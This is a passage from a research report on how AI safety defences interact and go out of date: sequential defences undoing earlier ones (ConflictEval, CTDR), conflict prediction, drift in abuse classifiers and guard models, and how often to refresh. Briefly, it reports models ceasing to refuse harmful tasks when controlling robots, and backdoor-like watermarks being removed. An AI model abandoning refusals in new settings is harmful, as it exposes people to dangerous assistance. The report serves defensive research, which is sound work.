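Retrieval does not solve this problem either. WikiBigEdit includes questions that require two updated facts, such as who makes the product that podcasts are named after (the iPod, made by Apple). Retrieval found both facts only 10% of the time, and even then the models often failed to combine them. A developer could add the most important consequences of an edit one by one, but would have to think of them first. Each extra edit to the weights also increases the risk of damage.

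The edit goes out of date when Berg leaves office, and the model will keep naming her until somebody edits it again. AlphaEdit's formula makes this second edit harder because it protects the first one. If the same key is in both Kₚ and K₁, the formula makes at most half of the intended change in each layer. The developer can avoid this by removing the old edit from the protected list, or by returning to the original model and applying a current list of facts in one batch. With retrieval, the developer only needs to replace the database entry.

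## Adding one defence after another: the ConflictEval experiment

Risks, laws and users' demands keep changing after a model's first safety training. A developer may have to correct an outdated fact this month, delete someone's personal data next month and reduce a newly discovered bias after that. Starting again from the original model would mean repeating every earlier defence, so it takes less work to apply the new one to the model already in use. *Defenses at Odds* examines how this affects the earlier defences. In its experiment, ConflictEval, researchers tested 144 pairs of defences, applying the second in each pair after the first. In 57 cases the later defence achieved its own aim but weakened the earlier one.

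### Six defences on six models

The researchers chose two defences for each of three risks:

- For safety, they used DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and CAT (continuous adversarial training). CAT slightly alters the numbers that represent the words of a harmful request and trains the model to respond safely anyway.
- For privacy, they used the unlearning methods NPO and RMU.
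- For fairness, they used Unbias, which unlearns stereotyped associations, and Task Vector. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to be more biased, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original.

The researchers tested a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from roughly one to eight billion weights. Each model first learned facts about fictitious authors from the TOFU test, so that it had "private" knowledge to forget. They then followed each defence with each of the four others that addressed a different risk from the first, which gave 24 ordered pairs per model.

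For every risk, a higher score is worse. Safety risk is the share of 404 harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, according to an automatic judge. Privacy risk measures how much of the end of each answer the model can still predict after it was supposed to forget that answer. Fairness risk is the distance of the StereoSet stereotype score from 50, divided by 50, so a score of 60 gives a risk of 0.2.

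### The Relative Regression Rate

The Relative Regression Rate (RRR) is the risk that returns, divided by the risk that the earlier defence had removed:

RRR = (R₂ − R₁) / (R₀ − R₁)

R₀ is the risk before any defence, R₁ the risk after the earlier defence and R₂ the risk after both. All three measure the risk that the earlier defence addressed. A rate of 0 means that the earlier defence's protection is unchanged, and a rate of 1 means that the risk has returned to R₀. A negative rate means that the later defence reduced the risk further.

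On the small Llama model, safety risk was 0.4670 after DPO. NPO then cut privacy risk from 0.7012 to 0.0562 but raised safety risk to 0.5095. The rate of 0.228 means that this increase of 0.0425 reversed 22.8% of DPO's reduction. DPO must have lowered the risk by 0.0425/0.228, or about 0.186, from a starting value of about 0.653. The model at first answered about 264 of the 404 requests harmfully, then about 189 after DPO and 206 after NPO.

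A high rate does not always mean a large increase in risk. When NPO followed DPO on Gemma 2 2B, the rate was 0.697, but safety risk rose by only 0.114 because DPO had achieved little. When Task Vector followed CAT on Qwen2.5 7B, the rate was lower, at 0.417, but the share of requests answered harmfully rose from 0.6% to 28.7%.

### Where the conflicts occurred

| Risk addressed first | Conflicts | Conflicts with a rate above 0.1 | Highest rate |
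|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 30 of 48 | 20 | 0.724 |
| Safety | 18 of 48 | 10 | 0.798 |
| Privacy | 9 of 48 | 1 | 0.125 |

Bias corrections were the easiest to undo, mostly because of CAT. CAT weakened the earlier fairness defence in all 12 of its runs, with rates from 0.188 to 0.724. The other later defences did so in 18 of 36 runs.

Testing CAT by itself would not have revealed this problem. It changed fairness risk by less than 0.04 on a model without other defences, but raised it by 0.04 to 0.18 when applied after Unbias. CAT therefore seems to bring back the model's old bias rather than add a new one. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) studies how a defence against one risk can change a model's exposure to others. A developer also has to run such tests on the model that already has the earlier defences.

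Unlearning held up best, probably in part because none of the later training data mentioned the fictitious authors. The privacy score also measures only whether the model can complete the original answers, so the model could have kept some of the knowledge.

In 81 of the 144 pairs, the later defence reduced the earlier risk further, though often by very little. On Gemma 7B, NPO lowered safety risk from 0.2673 after DPO to 0.1444, although the same sequence had reversed most of DPO's improvement on the smaller Gemma model. The largest improvement came on Qwen2.5 7B, where Task Vector lowered safety risk from 0.5528 after DPO to 0.1865. The judge checks only for harmful content, so some of these gains could come from poor answers rather than sensible refusals.

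### Which defence to apply first

The order can matter a great deal. These are the final risks on the small Llama model, which started with a safety risk of 0.6535 and a privacy risk of 0.7043:

| Order | Final safety risk | Final privacy risk | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, then NPO | 0.5095 | 0.0562 | 0.228 |
| NPO, then DPO | 0.2591 | 0.0729 | −0.003 |
| DPO, then RMU | 0.5248 | 0.0657 | 0.310 |
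| RMU, then DPO | 0.5553 | 0.0358 | −0.058 |

Applying NPO before DPO halved the number of harmful answers and raised privacy risk only slightly. On these results, a developer who knows that both defences will be needed should unlearn with NPO first.

The RRR measures damage to the earlier defence, but not whether that defence made the later one less effective. The results with RMU show this weakness. Applying RMU before DPO looks better by this rate, because DPO did not weaken RMU, but the final model gave harmful answers to more requests than with the opposite order. After RMU, DPO reduced safety risk by only 0.083, compared with 0.187 on the original model. Developers should therefore compare the final risks as well.

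### What MMLU does not detect

General knowledge hardly changed in most pairs. The largest fall in MMLU score was 3.1 points, on Llama 3 8B after DPO and Task Vector. When NPO undid 70% of DPO's protection on Gemma 2 2B, the MMLU score fell by only 0.4 points. A developer who checked only general ability after each update would have missed the conflict. The tests for harmful answers, private data and bias all need repeating, even when an update addresses only one of these risks.

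### Why the earlier protection weakens

The researchers suspected that a later defence sometimes moves a model's activations back towards where they were before the earlier one. To test this, they looked for a direction in the activations that corresponds to each risk. For safety, they used the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests. They measured how far each defence moved the activations along that direction. For example, if DPO moves an activation by −2 and NPO moves it by +1, NPO has undone half of DPO's change.

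They also reset the shift caused by each defence to its earlier value, without changing the rest of the activation. At some layers this made risky answers more likely, which is evidence that the protection depended on the shift.

In 11 pairs chosen for closer study, the later defence shifted the model's activations in the opposite direction to the earlier one in all eight pairs where protection weakened, and in the same direction in the other three. But the size of the opposing shift poorly predicted how much protection was lost. On the small Llama model, NPO's opposing shift was 1.8 times as large as DPO's original shift, but it reversed only 23% of the protection. On Gemma 2 2B, the opposing shift was just 5% as large as the original, but it reversed 70%. Opposing shifts are a plausible explanation for the lost protection, but other changes in the model must also matter.

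### The CTDR remedy

The researchers used this finding to develop Conflict-Triggered Directional Retention (CTDR). During training for the later defence, CTDR adds a penalty whenever the activations move against the shift that supported the earlier protection. It does not penalise movement in the same direction as that shift or at right angles to it. They tried it on six of the conflicts:

| Model | Order | RRR without CTDR | RRR with CTDR | Share of the later defence's gain kept |
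|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | DPO, then RMU | 0.310 | −0.053 | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | DPO, then NPO | 0.228 | −0.434 | 97.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | DPO, then NPO | 0.697 | 0.000 | 96.9% |
| Gemma 7B | CAT, then NPO | 0.222 | −0.439 | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | NPO, then CAT | 0.045 | 0.000 | 100.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Unbias, then CAT | 0.526 | −0.077 | 100.9% |

With CTDR, the small Llama model would end up with a safety risk of about 0.39 after DPO and NPO, instead of 0.51. The results are very good, but they come from the same conflicts that the researchers used to develop their explanation. CTDR also requires examples of the earlier risk and measurements from the model before and after the earlier defence. A company that keeps its old models and test data can provide these, but someone who downloads an already defended model usually cannot.

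### How far the results apply

The researchers trained each pair only once, so the count of 57 conflicts applies to these runs. Some conflicts had rates below 0.01 and could easily show up as slight improvements in another run. The consistent damage from CAT is much harder to explain by chance. All the models date from 2024 and are small by current standards.

Evidence from a wider range of models is less direct. *aiXamine* (2026) compared more than 120 models on 46 tests of safety, security and privacy. It found that gains in one area could come with losses in another, and that privacy results were almost unrelated to the others. But these models differ in many ways besides their defences, so the comparison cannot show which defence caused a loss.

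ConflictEval also leaves out differential privacy, data filtering, anti-fine-tuning and the editing of individual facts. Other experiments cover some of these gaps.

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, combined factual editing with unlearning on Llama 3 8B. The editing method MEMIT and the unlearning method RMU worked well together. Editing success was 0.97 out of 1 in the better order, and reversing the order changed it by only 0.01. The score on hazardous questions stayed near 29%, close to what guessing would give. When GradDiff replaced RMU, reversing the order changed editing success by 0.40. Each test used only 50 edits.

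The same study found that compression, which makes a model cheaper to run, can undo edits. When the researchers combined MEMIT with a method that sets a quarter of the weights to zero, the order in which they applied the two changed editing success by 0.24 but made almost no difference to MMLU scores. Editing generally worked better after this kind of compression, while unlearning usually worked better before compression.

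Later safety training may also erase edits. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on unrelated data reduced editing performance by an average of 38.1% when it changed all the weights, and by 28.7% with LoRA. AlphaEdit's edits are vulnerable too, because later fine-tuning can use the same little-used directions. A developer who plans both refusal training and a few factual corrections would therefore do better to make the corrections after the refusal training.

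Data filtering combines well with at least one later defence. O'Brien and colleagues took their models trained on filtered biology text and added circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's activations when it processes hazardous material. The combination was better than filtering alone at resisting direct manipulation of the activations and attacks that put 16 example questions and answers in the prompt. The two methods are less likely to undo each other because filtering keeps knowledge out of the model, while circuit-breaking interferes with its use.

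The closest evidence on anti-fine-tuning comes from Qi and colleagues, who found a rise in other harmful answers after TAR training. None of these experiments combined differential privacy with another defence in a language model. In theory, refusal training on new examples would leave the privacy guarantee intact, but unlearning could weaken it, because the forget set may contain private text that the guarantee covers.

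### Predicting which defences will conflict

There are 720 ways to order six defences, so developers would benefit from a rule that identifies bad combinations without training every version. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, propose one called DEF\CON. It has four steps:

1. Check whether both defences act at the same stage: on the data, during training or on the finished model. If they do, go to step 2. Otherwise, go to step 3.
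2. Check whether the later defence changes the whole model or dataset. If so, predict a conflict, because it will probably overwrite the earlier work. If it changes only some examples or nothing at all, predict no conflict.
3. Check whether the earlier defence relies on a weakness that an attacker could also use. If not, predict no conflict.
4. Check whether the later defence repairs that weakness. If so, predict a conflict.

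A company that wants to recognise stolen copies of its image classifier can add a white square to some training pictures and teach the classifier to give all of them the same label. This watermark works like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker might plant. A defence the company later applies to remove backdoors may therefore remove the watermark too.

Duddu and colleagues tested 30 new combinations on small image classifiers. DEF\CON predicted 27 correctly, while a simpler rule that treats any two defences from different stages as compatible predicted 18. After adjusting some settings, they reported a balanced accuracy of 86% for DEF\CON and 36% for the simpler rule. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for compatible and conflicting pairs. DEF\CON identified every compatible pair but missed two of the seven remaining conflicts, which is a more dangerous mistake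 than rejecting a compatible pair.

The rule would not help much with ConflictEval. All six of its defences change the weights of an already trained model. If that counts as a single stage, DEF\CON predicts a conflict for every pair, which would be wrong for 87 of the 144.

Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Landseer*, tested more than 700 combinations of defences on another small image classifier. They confirmed many earlier findings about pairs, but found conflicts in three pairs that DEF\CON had classed as compatible. One pair was differential privacy and fingerprinting, which identifies a stolen model by its behaviour. Differential privacy also conflicted with a defence against misleading images applied after it, but not with the removal of unusual training examples before it.

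The order mattered even when both steps were applied to the training data. In some combinations, changing whether unusual examples were removed before or after adding a watermark changed the watermark's detection score by more than 5%. DEF\CON can help a developer rule out some bad combinations, but the developer still needs to test the chosen sequence on the actual model.

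## How defences built on prior knowledge go out of date

Even if no later update weakens a defence, changes in facts, language, hazards and rules can make it less effective. It may then miss something new or block something that has become acceptable.

| What changes | What an outdated defence misses | What it wrongly blocks or denies |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | A new prime minister, because an earlier edit still names the old one | A rumour that has since turned out to be true |
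| Language | "Gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult | A former slur that a group now uses for itself |
| Hazards | A drug or laboratory technique that appeared after the developer collected the forget set | A lesson about a software flaw that everyone has since repaired |
| Rules and social norms | Material that a new law prohibits | Advice about a product that is now legal |

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, distinguish two kinds of change in the moderation of newspaper comments. In virtual drift, people write different comments, but moderators would still judge any given comment the same way. In real drift, the moderators' standard changes, for example because of a new law on hate speech. Virtual drift is easier to repair, because the old training examples still have the right labels and the developer only has to add new ones. After real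 drift, someone also has to find and correct the old labels that have become wrong.

### Abusive language over time

Most of the direct evidence comes from classifiers that detect abusive language. They don't generate text, but developers use such tools to clean training data, so abusive text they miss can be used to train a generative model.

Justen and colleagues used reader comments from a large German newspaper, with its professional moderators' decisions as labels. They trained one classifier on comments from the year before November 2019. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, fell from 0.655 in November 2019 to 0.473 in June 2020. The pandemic brought new topics and words, and "Corona" appeared 3,019 times in the test comments from March and April 2020.

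Outdated training data explains only part of this fall. A second classifier, trained on comments from the whole period, also got worse, from 0.693 to 0.572, so the later comments were probably harder to judge. The gap between the two classifiers grew from 0.04 to 0.10. This increase is a better measure of the effect of outdated data, but it may be too low, because two thirds of the second classifier's training data also came from before the test period.

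Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, compared two ways of dividing five collections of social media posts. They either split the posts at random or trained on the earliest 70% and tested on the latest 15%. The table shows the percentage of abusive posts that the best classifier for each collection detected:

| Collection | Period covered | Random split | Split by time |
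|---|---|---|---|
| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 84.0 | 40.2 |
| English, general abuse | 10 days | 83.8 | 77.4 |
| Italian, immigrants, Roma and Muslims | 26 months | 50.4 | 31.4 |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 55.0 | 42.4 |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 64.2 | 74.8 |

The large fall in the first row occurred because the classifier had seen almost nothing in training about *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show. The creators of the collection had used the show as a search term, and many of the later abusive tweets insulted its contestants. When Jin and colleagues removed words tied to particular topics, the loss in overall F1 shrank from 12.9 to 9.7 points.

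Detection improved for the Chinese collection even though it covers the longest period, but false alarms also increased. It was built by searching for general terms such as "feminism" and "gender discrimination" rather than for current events. This suggests that broadly chosen examples stay useful for longer, but the evidence comes from only one collection, in a different language and on a single kind of abuse.

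Newer language models can still do worse on more recent posts, despite having much more training data. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o had the best overall score, but its F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Its training data ran to October 2023, so a lack of recent text is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suggest that models rely too much on the older meanings of words, which are more common in the training data.

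The fall in F1 overstates how much GPT-4o got worse, because F1 for a category drops when the category becomes rarer. Judging by the scores of a model that labelled every post harmless, the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29%. After allowing for this, GPT-4o detected about 81% of hateful posts in both years, but its false alarms rose from about 31% to 36% of harmless posts.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence that new words cause errors. Di Bonaventura and colleagues used 341 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they contained a recent word or an older equivalent. The models should have judged both sentences in a pair the same way, but GPT-4o changed its answer for 9.4% of pairs, and six of the 20 models did so for more than 10%. Rankings on four standard hate speech tests did not reliably predict which models would handle new language best.

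A developer can also miss the problem by watching only for general changes in the text. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on older comments from news sites and tested it on comments from 2017. The measure of overall change in the text reached 0.08, far below the alarm level of 0.30. But attacks on people's identity had become more common by 3.3 percentage points, and the share of all comments that were toxic but undetected had risen by 1.2 points.

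### The age of the pretraining data

Language models, like classifiers, perform worse when their training data is old. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained four language models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022 respectively. They then fine-tuned and tested each one on dated tasks about news, tweets and scientific papers. A one-year gap between the pretraining data and the test lowered scores by an average of 0.41 points, even when the fine-tuning data came from the same year as the test. A one-year gap between the fine-tuning data and the test lowered them by 2.84 points.

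These were general tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about defences. They suggest that a developer can recover most of the loss by updating the post-training data, which takes far less work than pretraining again. But recent fine-tuning did not fully make up for old pretraining.

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) used finer time steps, pretraining a separate small model on each year's web text. Each model was best at predicting text from nearby years, and did worse on later text than on earlier text. Justen and colleagues found the same asymmetry with a classifier for newspaper comments, whose F1 fell by up to 0.31 on a later period but hardly at all on an earlier one.

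However, newer material is not always harder. Thomas and colleagues found that two GPT-5.6 models did better on questions about more recent news, in a collection ending in 2020, but worse on more recent scientific citations. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) recommends testing every combination of training and test years, because a single pair can be misleading.

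Test results go out of date too. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets with dated examples, Thomas and colleagues predicted the next year's score from either the latest year's score or the average of all earlier years' scores. Using the latest score instead of the average reduced the mean prediction error by about a third. A developer who wants to know how well a refusal policy works now should test it on recent requests.

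### Hazards missing from the training data

A defence would need fewer updates if it also worked on hazards its developer had not foreseen. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tested this with a guard model, a separate classifier that checks users' requests. The researchers removed every training example on four topics, then measured F1, in per cent, on requests about those topics:

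| Topic | Trained with the topic | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Violence | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Fraud | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The guard did well on three of the four topics left out of its training data, but the data still covered related material, including a second category about harm from misinformation, hate speech and cyberattacks. Copyright had no similar category in the data, which may explain why only that score fell sharply. A new way of committing fraud would probably resemble known fraud, but a new kind of harm might resemble nothing in the data.

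Other tests of guard models are less encouraging. *ProGuard* (2025) removed half the categories from each list of risks and found that most models struggled to recognise when unsafe content fell outside the remaining categories. In *DynaGuard* (2025), training on ordinary safety data raised a small guard model's F1 from 41.0% to 79.6% on standard safety tests, but only from 26.7% to 33.3% on unfamiliar rules.

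There is less evidence about refusals trained into the generative model itself. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that models sometimes stop refusing harmful tasks when they control a robot instead of answering in a chat. The study used one wording per task and few trials, so how often this happens is uncertain, but it does show that refusal training can fail on a familiar hazard in an unfamiliar setting.

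Defences can also go out of date when the rules change. *SingGuard* (2026) explains that guard models often learn to link kinds of content to fixed labels, so putting a new policy in the prompt may not change their judgement. It therefore trains on the same content under different policies, changing the correct label each time. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that recognising unsafe images and following a changed policy are separate abilities, and that larger models follow changed policies better, but still not reliably.

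Keeping the rules outside the model's weights can help. The system in *CourtGuard* (2026) looks up a written policy before judging. When the researchers replaced its safety policy with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism, the system reached 90% accuracy without further training. But people who run a downloaded model can leave it out, as they can other external safeguards.

### What a refresh requires

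The amount of training needed to update a defence varies enormously. These examples from the cases above involve different models and chips, so they give only a rough idea of scale:

| Kind of refresh | What the developer prepares | Example of the training involved |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge edit | The new fact | About three seconds per edit in a large batch, for a model with six billion weights |
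| Unlearning run | A new forget set and a suitable retain set | 250 steps of RMU, for a model with eight billion weights |
| Round of post-training | A revised policy and new examples | Ten minutes on eight chips for simple refusals; 500 steps on 1,024 chips for the most expensive method |
| Pretraining again | A corrected filter and the whole dataset | 3.14 × 10²² operations, for a model with 6.9 billion weights |

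Continuing an earlier pretraining run can take less computation than starting again. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) updated a model with three billion weights in monthly steps on web text from 2013 to 2024, mixing in older text to prevent forgetting. Training used 440 billion tokens in all. Seven models trained from scratch, about one every two years, together used 1.16 trillion tokens and predicted text only slightly better.

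Continued pretraining saves tokens only if the developer needs a current model throughout those years. Training the last of the seven models alone took 220 billion tokens, half as many as all the monthly updates combined. Continued pretraining also does not remove hazardous knowledge that an old filter let through, and it may strengthen that knowledge if the developer reuses the old text without filtering it again.

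Updating a classifier takes very little training. Xin and colleagues updated one with a single pass through 800 recent examples, changing only a small set of additional weights, and the share of toxic comments it detected rose from 84.5% to 87.8%. They chose examples the classifier was likely to get wrong and report that this worked better than choosing at random. That comparison is doubtful because they report both a lower detection rate and a smaller share of missed toxic comments for the random update, which should be impossible on the same test set.

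Updating a defence takes a lot of work besides computing. Someone has to notice the new hazard, collect and label examples, and retest earlier defences, which the update may have weakened. GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, concludes that safeguards take significant resources to maintain.

### How often to refresh

A simple model shows what a developer gains by refreshing a defence more often. Suppose new hazards appear at a steady rate of λ per month, and each refresh covers every hazard known at that moment. If the developer refreshes every T months, the number of uncovered hazards rises from zero to λT and then drops back to zero. The average is λT/2, so refreshing twice as often halves it.

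If four new hazards appear each month, a defence refreshed monthly leaves an average of two uncovered, and one refreshed yearly leaves 24. Delays reduce the advantage of frequent refreshes. If it takes two months to discover a hazard and prepare examples, another eight hazards are uncovered at any time. The averages rise to ten and 32, so refreshing 12 times as often cuts the number of uncovered hazards by only about two thirds.

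Now ignore the delay, but suppose that every refresh permanently lowers the model's general score by c = 0.5 points. To compare the two kinds of harm, the developer also has to decide how many points it is worth to have one fewer uncovered hazard. Call this number w, and let it be 0.1. The total cost over the first year is

wλT/2 + 12c/T

| Time between refreshes | Average uncovered hazards | Points lost in a year | Total cost |
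|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| 3 months | 6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 6 months | 12 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 24 | 0.5 | 2.9 |

Monthly refreshes are the worst choice here. The best interval between refreshes is √(24c/(wλ)), or about five and a half months. If each refresh reduced performance by only 0.05 points, the best interval would be about seven weeks. When hazards appear four times as fast, the best interval is half as long.

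Real hazards appear irregularly, as the newspaper comments from the pandemic show, and one serious hazard can justify an immediate update. The loss from each update can also grow as edits accumulate. If the developer avoids most of that damage by starting from the original model each time, frequent updates mainly require more computation and staff time.

Some evidence from outside safety research supports periodic retraining as a middle course. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) used a classifier to predict which questions would attract interest on an online forum. Without retraining, the classifier's score fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 within a year, on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Retraining it every three months kept the score much steadier.

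### Whether only prior-knowledge methods age

Defences that need no list of hazards can still go out of date. Differential privacy comes closest to avoiding this, because its guarantee for the original training data lasts. But the model's factual knowledge still ages, and a law could require a stricter privacy budget than the developer chose.

Other defences go out of date because the technology around them changes. For example, protective noise added to photographs can fail against a new image editor. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) describes a similar weakness in safety classifiers that use a language model's internal signals as input. Updating the model can change those signals and make the classifier fail, even though no new hazard has appeared.

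A defence may also depend on a service that closes. Longpre and colleagues filtered training data with Perspective API, a widely used tool that scores text for toxicity. When *Hatevolution* introduced new words, Perspective API changed its answers less often than most models did. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will shut down after 31 December 2026, and users will get no direct help moving to another tool. Developers who rely on it will have to find a replacement before they can filter new data, and the replacement's scores may differ.

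Some prior-knowledge methods age slowly. If a person asks a company to delete a particular set of letters, the forget set will still be correct in ten years. A filter for the genomes of known viruses will keep covering those viruses, though not new ones. Other methods also age, but prior-knowledge methods have an additional weakness, because the list they rely on can become incomplete or incorrect.

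### Broad categories and released weights

Developers can slow this ageing by defining hazards broadly. A filter for text about making explosives needs fewer updates than a list of named explosives. The results for fraud and violence suggest that a classifier can often recognise new examples of a familiar harm. They can also label the data with a current language model, whose newer knowledge helps identify recent terms.

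Jin and colleagues provide some support for using a newer model. They used OpenAssistant, a language model released years after the English tweets in their study, to classify those tweets without special training. Its F1 was 71.5% on the latest tweets about sexism and racism and 64.3% on a random sample, so it did not have the older classifiers' problem with later posts. The researchers think the later tweets were easier for it because they contained more swearing. The best specialised classifier still scored slightly higher on those tweets, at 74.7%.

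Broad categories also block more harmless material, and a current model eventually goes out of date. More seriously, neither approach can update weights that people have already downloaded, such as those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Old models can stay popular for years. Longpre and colleagues estimated that in April 2023, models pretrained before 2020 still made up about 58% of downloads from Hugging Face, a major site for sharing models.

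If users give an old model documents about a newer hazard, its refusal training may not cover the subject. A developer about to release weights therefore has more reason to choose broad categories, and accept some extra false alarms, than a company that can correct its model next month.
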